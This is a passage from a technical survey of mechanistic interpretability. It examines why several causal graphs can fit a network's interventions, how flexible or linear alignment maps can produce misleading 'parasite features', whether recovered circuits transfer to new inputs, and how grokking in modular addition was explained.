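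They then tried to interpret each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. Working forward from the inputs, they listed every gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with a neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, although a diagram in the paper gives 25. The search considered only gates stored in single neurons, so it would have missed any spread over several.

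The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT in at most three levels. They tested two of them:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

A search over every way of assigning the intermediate gates of two formulas to groups of neurons found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each formula. These assignments are possible locations for two algorithms, and the count doesn't cover the other 54 formulas. The 85 circuits passed an easier test, because they only had to produce the right outputs.

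Some of these rivals may be compatible with each other. For example, the first layer of an invented network of the same size stores *P* = A AND NOT B, *Q* = B AND NOT A, and *R* = A AND B. Its second layer stores *U* = *P* + *Q* + *R*, which equals A OR B, and *V* = 1 − *R*, which equals NOT (A AND B). The output is 1 if *U* + *V* is at least 2. If we swap in *P* from another input, *U* + *V* becomes the new *P* plus the old *Q* plus 1, so the output is 1 whenever the new *P* or the old *Q* is 1, as the second formula predicts. If we swap in *U*, the output is 1 only when the new *U* and the old *V* are both 1, as the first formula predicts.

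Both formulas pass because each describes a different layer, and one longer graph could include both. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so its totals can include pairs that a more complete graph would reconcile.

Larger networks had more explanations. The researchers repeated the search on networks trained on various logic gates. As the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect assignment. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished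 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These experiments show that more than one causal graph can pass the tests. But they are a poor guide to how many causal graphs would pass for a language model, because XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, so there are few cases that could distinguish two graphs.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one graph in these experiments, and the paper questions whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. A network may also use a more complicated algorithm than it needs. Researchers could instead require a graph to account for all of the network's activations, with a causal reason for leaving any component out. This would exclude many of the 85 circuits, but the remaining graphs would be larger and closer to the computation graph that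 the researcher wanted to simplify.

### Why unrestricted alignment maps fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation of activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other reversible functions as alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no restriction on the map, a perfect match exists for any network and algorithm that meet five conditions:

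- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- At every layer, for any output, some setting of the activations makes the network produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each high-level variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
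- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The last condition limits the theorem to algorithms that solve the same task as the network. The theorem covers both ways of adding three numbers in the earlier example, but it doesn't imply that a network that adds also implements an algorithm for multiplication.

We can illustrate the proof with the adding network. Suppose the base, (1, 2, 3), is input number 17 and the source, (4, 5, 7), is input number 42. We choose a map that turns a layer's activations into two coordinates, each equal to the input number, so the base becomes (17, 17) and the source becomes (42, 42). We then say that the first coordinate stores *S*, the sum of the first two numbers in the input. The definition allows this because *S* can be worked out from the input number.

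Replacing the first coordinate of the base with that of the source gives (42, 17). No ordinary input has mismatched coordinates, so we can choose which activations this pair stands for. The graph with *S* predicts an output of 12, so we choose activations that make the network output 12. To show instead that the network stores *T*, the sum of the last two numbers, we choose activations that make it output 13. The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist, and there are enough of them for every mismatched pair to have its own. Repeating this at each layer fits the entire graph.

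A map like this already contains the high-level model's predictions, so its perfect score is almost no evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. Their proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, a question they investigated separately.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks that can run in reverse as flexible alignment maps, and tested them on the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects for equality. With rotations, the variables for equality were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With the flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

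The maps didn't fit every graph in practice. IIA stayed around 50 per cent for a rival graph in which the network stores the identity of the first object. Further experiments suggested that the information was present and that the maps were too small to use it.

The most striking result was in indirect object identification, where IIA reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The high-level model had one inner variable, for whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" follows ABBA, so the answer is "Juana".

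An untrained model cannot do this task, so these models fail the theorem's fifth condition and the theorem doesn't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the map learned to do the task. Its input activations still contained information about the sentence, and it could learn which changes to them would produce the right name.

A researcher can control for this by running the same search on an untrained network and disregarding any score that the untrained network can match. Here the control would reject the most flexible maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score followed the model's accuracy much more closely, though it was sometimes higher.

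A control of this kind can reveal a map that performs the computation itself, but it cannot distinguish between two graphs that both score well only on the trained network. Restricting the search to linear maps can make it fail even when the graph is correct, because networks appear to store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

One could allow more complex maps but penalise them for their complexity. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity, and researchers who trained probes debated the same trade-off for years without settling it. A more practical check is to test the maps on material left out of training. When the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, the flexible maps had a low IIA.

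### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* shows that restricting the maps does not fully solve the problem. It uses a deliberately absurd high-level model of English grammar, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. This model predicts "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model does not work this way, but an interchange intervention can make it appear to.

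Suppose a model has a direction for grammatical number, and it produces "are" if the value *n* along this direction is above 0 and "is" if it is below. We add a neuron *g* that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Both subjects are singular, so let *n* be −0.5 in both sentences. The activations (*g*, *n*) are then (−1, −0.5) for the man sentence and (1, −0.5) for the woman sentence.

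We now swap the value along *w* = (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two, with the man sentence as the base and the woman sentence as the source. The formula for DAS gives

*w* · (*h*(source) − *h*(base)) = 0.71 × 2 + 0.71 × 0 = 1.42

new *h* = (−1, −0.5) + 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 0.5)

Now *n* is above 0, so the model produces "are", as the absurd graph predicts. The reverse swap moves the woman sentence to (0, −1.5), and the model produces "is", again as the graph predicts. The intervention uses the difference in gender to move the activations along the number direction, although the model never connects gender and number. Such a combination is called a parasite feature.

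This graph would fail a simpler test, because without any intervention the model correctly continues the woman sentence with "is", which the graph doesn't predict. Parasite features are more dangerous when the proposed graph also gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

Real networks already have many directions that separate inputs, so a parasite feature doesn't require an added neuron. The paper proves that a linear map can create a parasite feature from any two distinct directions, one that separates two classes of input and one that steers the output, if the classes are far enough apart. For example, suppose that inputs from different classes differ by at least 9 along the separating direction and inputs from the same class by at most 1. Along the steering direction, every input is at −3 or 3, and the output is reliably one answer below −1 and the other above 1. A swap between classes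 then has to move the activations by more than 4, from −3 to beyond 1. A swap within a class has to move them by less than 2, so that the output doesn't change. A map that turns each unit of difference between inputs into one unit of steering meets both requirements. Rotations can also create parasite features, but only under stricter conditions, because they can't stretch distances.

### Two parasite features in language models

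The researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than those of DAS to look for parasite features. Each map rotates activation space and then applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates.

The first experiment used the absurd rule about gender and verbs. In Pythia-1B, interventions with the new maps had strong effects, larger than those with rotations alone. The researchers also tested the rule in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best intervention typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb over the other verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so plain rotations may have found a parasite feature there too, though the researchers did not establish this. For comparison, an intervention on actual number agreement in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74.

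The second experiment revisited the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which DAS had failed to align well in the benchmark described earlier. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the new maps, the researchers could produce this effect at layer 20, which by the usual standard meant they had found the variable.

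Several checks suggested that the researchers hadn't found a real carry variable. They trained the same kind of map to make the carry signal change the answer by other amounts. Changing it by 3, for example, would turn 91 into 88 instead of 81. This worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 9, although carrying a one should never have such an effect. They also deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the original map had found. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The paper acknowledges that other components may have compensated for the deletion. Llama could also have a real carry variable that it stores non-linearly.

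A further check moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the output at each. In both parasitic cases, activations from ordinary inputs lay in a region where the output did not change. These activations differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb number agreement, activations from singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

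These checks require the researcher to judge which variables are unrelated. The paper defines a parasite feature as joining two "causally independent" directions, but defines independence only informally. Linguists already know that gender does not determine the number of an English verb, but when nobody yet understands a behaviour, the researcher may be trying to find out whether two variables are related.

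### An earlier argument about illusions

Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024. It arises when one direction in activation space separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while a second, dormant direction can change the output but does not normally separate the inputs. Swapping activations along a combination of these directions activates the dormant one and changes the output. They considered explanations based on such interventions unfaithful, because the explanations rely on the first direction, which has no effect on the output.

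Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can lie partly in such a region, so this alone does not make an explanation wrong. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they also argued that explanations found with DAS remain useful because they let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

The reply is less effective against *Parasite Features*. *Parasite Features* objects only that the network does not use the separating direction to control the steering direction. This objection can hold even if the separating direction has a real function elsewhere in the network and the steering direction varies on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues' point about usefulness still applies in part. A parasite feature may satisfy an engineer who only wants to change verbs, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose a verb.

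### Different circuits for the same task

Circuit discovery does not require an alignment map, but it also produces several answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained a sequence of five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. The task stayed the same, but the words came from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control mixture. Running automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) three times for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

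In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits for rare and common words came from repeating the extraction with new samples of words. Two circuits from different conditions had on average 37 per cent of their combined edges in common, and two from the same condition had 39 per cent. The low overlap between conditions is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism. Across all five models, circuits from one run were about as accurate on the prompts of another run as on their own.

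The researchers then tested what the differing edges did. In the largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges specific to one condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. So 97 per cent of the benefit carried over to words of other frequencies, whereas edges specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. This share was lowest in the smallest model, at 81 per cent.

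These edges weren't essential either. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit. Different sets of edges could evidently complete the same core, and a small difference in the data can determine which of several redundant routes ACDC keeps.

Two further experiments support the conclusion that the model uses one mechanism for all the words. The researchers swapped activations at the final position between prompts with words of different frequencies. In all but the smallest model, at least 94 per cent of these swaps made the model produce the source prompt's target, almost the same rate as for swaps between prompts with words of similar frequency. They also trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and their method correctly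 detected different mechanisms in them. The experiments could therefore have found specialised mechanisms if the differences were large enough, but they wouldn't have detected specialisation at individual token positions or in features within a component.

Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the results for individual edges suggest. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. It did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, though the other main findings held there.

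The result also depended on how strict the circuit test was. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. In the largest model, the shared core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under this lenient test than under one that kept only the selected edges. Such a lenient test can make incomplete circuits look equally good, which increases the number of apparent rivals.

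### Can several graphs count as one explanation?

Circuits that have different edges but do the same thing could be treated as versions of one explanation, and the copying experiment gives some reason to do this. The edges shared by all conditions (the shared core) involved a disproportionate number of previous-token heads and induction heads, which together are the standard explanation of copying in transformers. In Pythia-1B, every head that the researchers classified as an induction head belonged to the shared core. The heads and their roles varied much less across conditions than the edges did.

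*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This requires a lot of computation, since the full set of extractions took about 736 GPU hours. It can also miss edges that contribute, because an edge on a redundant route may appear in only a minority of runs.

The larger difficulty is deciding when two graphs are equivalent. If they only need to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, the graph that stores *S* and the graph that stores *T* are equivalent, even though interventions were supposed to distinguish them. If they must also agree under every possible intervention, almost no two circuits will be equivalent. For instance, two circuits with different backup routes respond differently when a researcher disables one of those routes. A researcher has to choose a standard between these extremes, and the number of distinct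 explanations depends on that choice.

Another option is to accept more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* draws a comparison with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two describe the world in terms of different entities but give the same experimental predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, an explanation of a network might only need to support accurate predictions or effective control, in which case having several would do no harm.

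A researcher who accepts more than one graph can no longer claim to have recovered *the* algorithm that a network runs, which is what Mueller and colleagues originally hoped to do. The comparison with mechanics also holds only for graphs that give the same answers for everything someone wants to predict. The toxicity and group-mention graphs for refusal, described at the start, give different answers for some harmless questions, so the comparison does not apply to them. A researcher who is content with either graph has to say which predictions matter, and then test them on inputs where the two graphs give different answers.

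## Why should a graph that fits the tested inputs hold for new ones?

Even if the tests ruled out every causal graph but one, they would have done so on a limited set of inputs. To predict what the network will do on other inputs, a researcher has to assume that the same variables and rules still apply.

### Two networks that differ on one input

The discussion below the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* contains a simple construction. For any graph that matches a network on inputs 1 to *n*, one can define a second network that behaves exactly like the first on those inputs but contradicts the graph on input *n* + 1. The graph fits both networks equally well until someone tries that input.

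The version in the discussion has only an input and an output, but the idea also works with inner variables. Suppose network A computes *h* = *x* + 1 and outputs 2*h*. Network B computes the same *h*, but outputs 2*h* if *x* is at most 3 and 0 otherwise. A researcher proposes the graph for network A and tests it on the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

| Test | Graph's prediction | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
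| *x* = 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *x* = 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *x* = 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| *x* = 1, with *h* from *x* = 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| *x* = 4 (not tested) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every interchange intervention among the three tested inputs succeeds, so interchange intervention accuracy is 1.00 for both networks. Network B has an extra arrow from *x* directly to the output. But if we hold *h* fixed and change *x* from 1 to 2 or 3, the output stays the same, so no test on these inputs can detect the arrow.

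The post's author replied that this is unsurprising, and that researchers need assumptions to rule out cases like network B. Anyone who generalises from a sample needs such assumptions. Working through network B's whole computation graph would reveal the exception. But a small graph is meant to spare people that work, and researchers rarely prove that the parts they left out will stay unimportant on other inputs.

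Real circuits also stop fitting when the inputs change in seemingly minor ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of variants of the same task that differed only in surface features. Each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs.

### The right output from the wrong cause

The post instead argues that a graph can misdescribe a network even on the inputs it fits. Its example is a network with two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each 0 or 1. An inner variable *X*₃ copies *X*₁, and the output copies *X*₃, so *X*₂ has no effect on the output. But the two inputs are always equal, so the researcher only sees (0, 0) and (1, 1).

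The high-level model is a chain of three variables, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and *Y*₃, in which *Y*₂ copies *Y*₁ and *Y*₃ copies *Y*₂. Suppose the alignment map correctly pairs *Y*₂ with *X*₃ and *Y*₃ with the output, but pairs *Y*₁ with the wrong input, *X*₂. On the input (0, 0), setting *Y*₂ to 1 changes *Y*₃ to 1, and setting *X*₃ to 1 changes the network's output to 1. The other interventions on *Y*₂ match too, so the high-level model counts as a causal abstraction, although it represents *X*₂ as the cause of the output. On the input (1, 0), the high-level model predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

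The post's definition tests interventions only on the inner variable. Changing *X*₂ alone would expose the mistake, because the output would stay the same, but it would also create an input outside the permitted set, such as (0, 1). The toxicity and group-mention graphs for refusal can be confused in the same way if the two properties always occur together.

One commenter suggested attaching the condition "*x*₁ = *x*₂" to the graph, arguing that networks do learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and that researchers should be allowed to describe them. The buckets that Li and colleagues use similarly mark out the inputs on which a graph is nearly perfect. The post's author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the graph a good explanation. That reply is convincing for someone who wants to understand generalisation.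 We can use the condition to tell when to stop trusting the graph, but if we knew that *X*₁ is the cause, we could predict the output for all four possible inputs.

The author also doubts that the problem can be fixed easily. A single run on (1, 0) fixes it in this example, but the problem is much harder in a language model, where many properties of a text occur together and nobody has a list of the ones that need separating.

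### Native variables and short descriptions

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to expect some graphs to hold on new inputs better than others. They return to the task of comparing two pairs of objects for equality. Suppose a child can do this with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and we think the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. We would then expect the child to succeed when a pair of arrows replaces the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. The arrows only have to set an inner variable correctly to "same" or "different", and the rest of the algorithm can run as before. If the child fails, we should conclude that the variable never stood for sameness in general.

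The prediction therefore depends on whether the system converts new kinds of input into the right values of its inner variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that it will if the variables in the researcher's graph are foreign to the system's workings. If the variables are native to the system, they expect the graph to be a useful guide to unobserved inputs. The earlier alignment map that stored each input's number gives an extreme example of a foreign variable. It fitted the tested inputs perfectly but gives us no basis for predicting what the system will do with others.

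Their other consideration is compression. People who look for an algorithm usually look for a short, general one, and learning systems may favour such algorithms too. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that both humans and neural networks learn in ways consistent with minimum description length, the principle of preferring the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. On this principle, network A is more likely than network B, because B needs an extra condition. If every extra bit of description halved the chance that training would produce a given rule, a condition that took ten bits to describe would make B about a thousand times less likely than A.

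This is a reasonable argument, but its premises are uncertain. Networks only tend towards short rules, and they also memorise. A rule that is short in a programmer's notation may take many weights to implement, and the reverse can also happen.

It is also unclear how to tell whether a variable is native. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this idea partly justifies using linear maps, but they expect researchers to need more complex maps too, and think the right restriction may differ between systems and tasks. Parasite features can arise even with linear maps. Defining "native" as "gives correct predictions on new inputs" would make the argument circular.

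The forum post's example is a harder case for this argument than network B. The graph that names *X*₂ as the cause is exactly as short as the one that names *X*₁, and both inputs are variables of the network itself, so neither compression nor nativeness favours the correct graph. Compression gives us a reason to dismiss arbitrary exceptions, but not to choose between two equally simple rules that agree on all the data.

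Geiger, Harding and Icard say only that native variables will "likely" be a productive guide. Their claim is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by using graphs to predict how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Which parts have to stay the same

Scientists in other fields also need to know when a causal finding applies somewhere new. For example, a drug trial in one city may not show how the drug will work in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study a version of this problem that they call transportability. They aim to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population that researchers can observe but not experiment on.

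Their main tool is the selection diagram, a causal graph with a mark on every variable whose rule may differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming its rule is the same in both. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines an effect as transportable if the diagram, the observations from both populations and the experimental results always uniquely determine the effect in the new population. A complete procedure exists for checking this, so once researchers agree on the diagram, they can determine whether the effect transfers before collecting any data.

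In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common each value of some property *z* is. The effect in the new population is then

Σ (effect among cases with value *z* in the experiment) × (share of *z* in the new population)

where the sum runs over all the values of *z*. Suppose that deleting a certain direction from a model's activations lowers its refusal rate by 60 percentage points on English prompts and 20 points on French ones. In a test set that is 90 per cent English, the average effect is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 points. If half the prompts in deployment are French, the formula gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 points.

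This calculation assumes that the effect within each language stays the same. It also requires the original experiment to have included both languages. If some users write in Swahili, the sum needs a term that nobody has measured.

Joshi and colleagues propose applying this theory to interpretability. Their example is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a vector makes a model more honest on one set of prompts, researchers still need to know whether it works on other kinds of prompt, in deployment or in another model. Joshi and colleagues attribute failures of model editing, such as edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, to unexamined assumptions about transportability. But they say that whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit will work on is an open question, and that interpretability researchers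 have largely not adopted its tools.

One difficulty is deciding which variables to mark. A network's weights don't change when its inputs do, so every rule in the computation graph stays fixed. But each rule in a high-level model summarises many rules in the network, and the summary can become wrong on new inputs. In network B, the rule "the output is 2*h*" is correct when *x* is 3 and wrong when *x* is 4. A correct selection diagram would therefore mark the output, but a researcher who had tested only the inputs 1 to 3 would have had no reason to mark it.

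So researchers can use transportability theory to work out what follows from their assumptions about what stays the same, but they still have to find out whether those assumptions are true. The theory helps in practice by making the assumptions specific enough to test. In the refusal example, a researcher could measure the effect on a small sample of French prompts from deployment and check whether it is still 20 points.

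### What formal guarantees cover

Two methods from 2026 come with mathematical guarantees, but neither guarantee extends to an arbitrary new distribution of inputs.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that adding or removing a few examples can change which circuit a discovery method finds. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Make a smaller dataset by deleting each example with a fixed probability, which is 0.6 in their main experiments on images.
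2. Run the discovery method on what remains, and repeat this for 1,000 random deletions.
3. Keep a component if the runs show, with high confidence, that the method would include it more than 95 per cent of the time. Rule it out if the method would exclude it that often, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The decision to keep or rule out a component then holds, with 99.9 per cent confidence, under any *r* edits to the original dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. An edited example can affect a run only if it is not deleted, which happens 40 per cent of the time. One edit can therefore lower a component's share of the votes from 95 per cent to 55 per cent at worst, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 31 per cent, so the main guarantee for images covers only one. Anani and colleagues reach as many as 59 edits with larger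 datasets, but at the same 95 per cent threshold this requires deleting about 99 per cent of the examples in each run.

The guarantee covers which components the procedure selects, not what the network will do on a new input. If every photograph of a crocodile in a dataset shows it on land, the procedure may very reliably select components that detect land. A few edits to the dataset could add crocodiles in water, but the guarantee does not cover replacing the whole dataset.

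Anani and colleagues also tested their circuits on unfamiliar images. For images of each class of object, they ran only the circuit for that class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, they report that the certified circuits were 94 per cent accurate and ordinary circuits 60 per cent.

The full network was only 7 per cent accurate on the same photographs, so the certified circuits must have disagreed with it on at least 87 per cent of them. The circuits may isolate useful features of each class, but they don't predict the network's behaviour on these images. The measure is also easy to satisfy, since a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent.

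Certified Interventional Fidelity, Asiaee's method for the earlier margins of error, gives guarantees about a score averaged over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. An evaluator can test suspected failures more often without biasing the average, because the method gives less weight to oversampled interventions. This makes rare failures easier to find, but the guarantee still applies to the original two distributions.

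We can work out how much such a guarantee implies about a different distribution of inputs. If no kind of input is more than *K* times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, and the interventions stay the same, then

new failure rate ≤ *K* × old failure rate

Suppose a graph has a certified failure rate of at most 1 per cent, and legal documents make up 1 per cent of the tested inputs. The graph could fail on every legal document and still meet the guarantee. If half the inputs in deployment are legal documents, *K* is 50 and the failure rate could reach 50 per cent. If the tested distribution contains no legal documents, no value of *K* is large enough and the guarantee does not cover them.

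A third kind of guarantee does cover some untested inputs. According to Anani and colleagues, Hadad and co-workers used formal verification in 2026 to certify that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to its input. Such a certificate would rule out an exception like the one in network B if that exception lay close enough to a tested input. But exact verification has so far limited the method to small models and simple image datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

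### Whether another model has the same mechanism

Researchers sometimes use "generalise" to mean that a mechanism found in one model also exists in others, which is a separate question from whether a graph holds for new inputs. A graph might describe one model correctly on every input and be wrong about a second model that learned another algorithm. Many models might also share a mechanism that fails on the same unusual inputs, so finding it in ten models would not show that it works on those inputs.

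Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that it isn't obvious what "the same mechanism" means across models. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 in one model has no special relation to head 1 in another. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

- They perform the same function.
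- They appear at a similar stage of training.
- They occupy similar positions, such as the middle layers.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The test used Pythia language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. At 16 points in training, Trott measured each head's average share of attention from a token to the one before it, using sentences from ten English stories.

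The heads emerged at a consistent time in all four model sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention across all the models, though larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and to a greater degree. The heads' positions varied more than their timing: in the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, even though the runs had the same architecture and training data.

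A researcher who found such a head in one Pythia model could therefore expect to find one in another, but would have to repeat the search. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, a simple behaviour in closely related models. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and did not intervene on them to test whether they affect the models' predictions.

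## Do algorithms recovered from small networks explain how those networks generalise?

Recovered graphs are most likely to explain generalisation in small networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers know the right answer to every possible input and can check a graph's predictions on all of them. Some of these networks also show a pattern called grokking. They soon answer every training example correctly, but their accuracy on held-out examples stays near chance for thousands more training steps before suddenly rising to almost 100 per cent. Both accuracies barely change during the delay, so researchers have to look inside the network to see what is changing.

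Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in modular addition, which adds two numbers, divides by a fixed number *p* and keeps the remainder. On a clock, *p* is 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for *p* = 113, and tested it on the rest. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs rose only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

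### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. Let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where the whole number *k* is called the frequency and sets how far apart successive numbers are on the circle. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* by cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
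2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

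A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when *c* is the remainder of *a* + *b*. For example, let *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, so the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. With *k* = 1, step 2 gives cos(8*w*) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62. Steps 3 and 4 then give these scores:

| Possible answer *c* | Score from *k* = 1 | Score from *k* = 2 | Total |
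|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads the next-highest answers by only 0.38. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because answers that are next to each other on one circle are further apart on the other. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

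This algorithm explains why the network can answer pairs it never saw in training, which a lookup table of the training pairs could not do. Each number appears in each position in about 34 training pairs, so the network has plenty of data to learn where that number belongs on each circle. The remaining steps are the same for every pair.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise. The algorithm also implies that the output weights need only ten directions in the space of MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all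 113 answers equal probability.

### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to define two measures computable at any point in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five frequencies kept, and it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the rotation algorithm.

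The measures divide training into three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is not yet using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The network loses its memorised answers, and test loss drops suddenly |

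The rotation algorithm develops gradually over thousands of epochs while test accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy then improves suddenly when the memorised answers stop interfering with the algorithm.

The measures could not have forecast the improvement, because researchers need the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when grokking will happen. The held-out pairs are new but in-distribution, since they combine numbers that the network has seen in many other pairs.

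### A second algorithm for the same task

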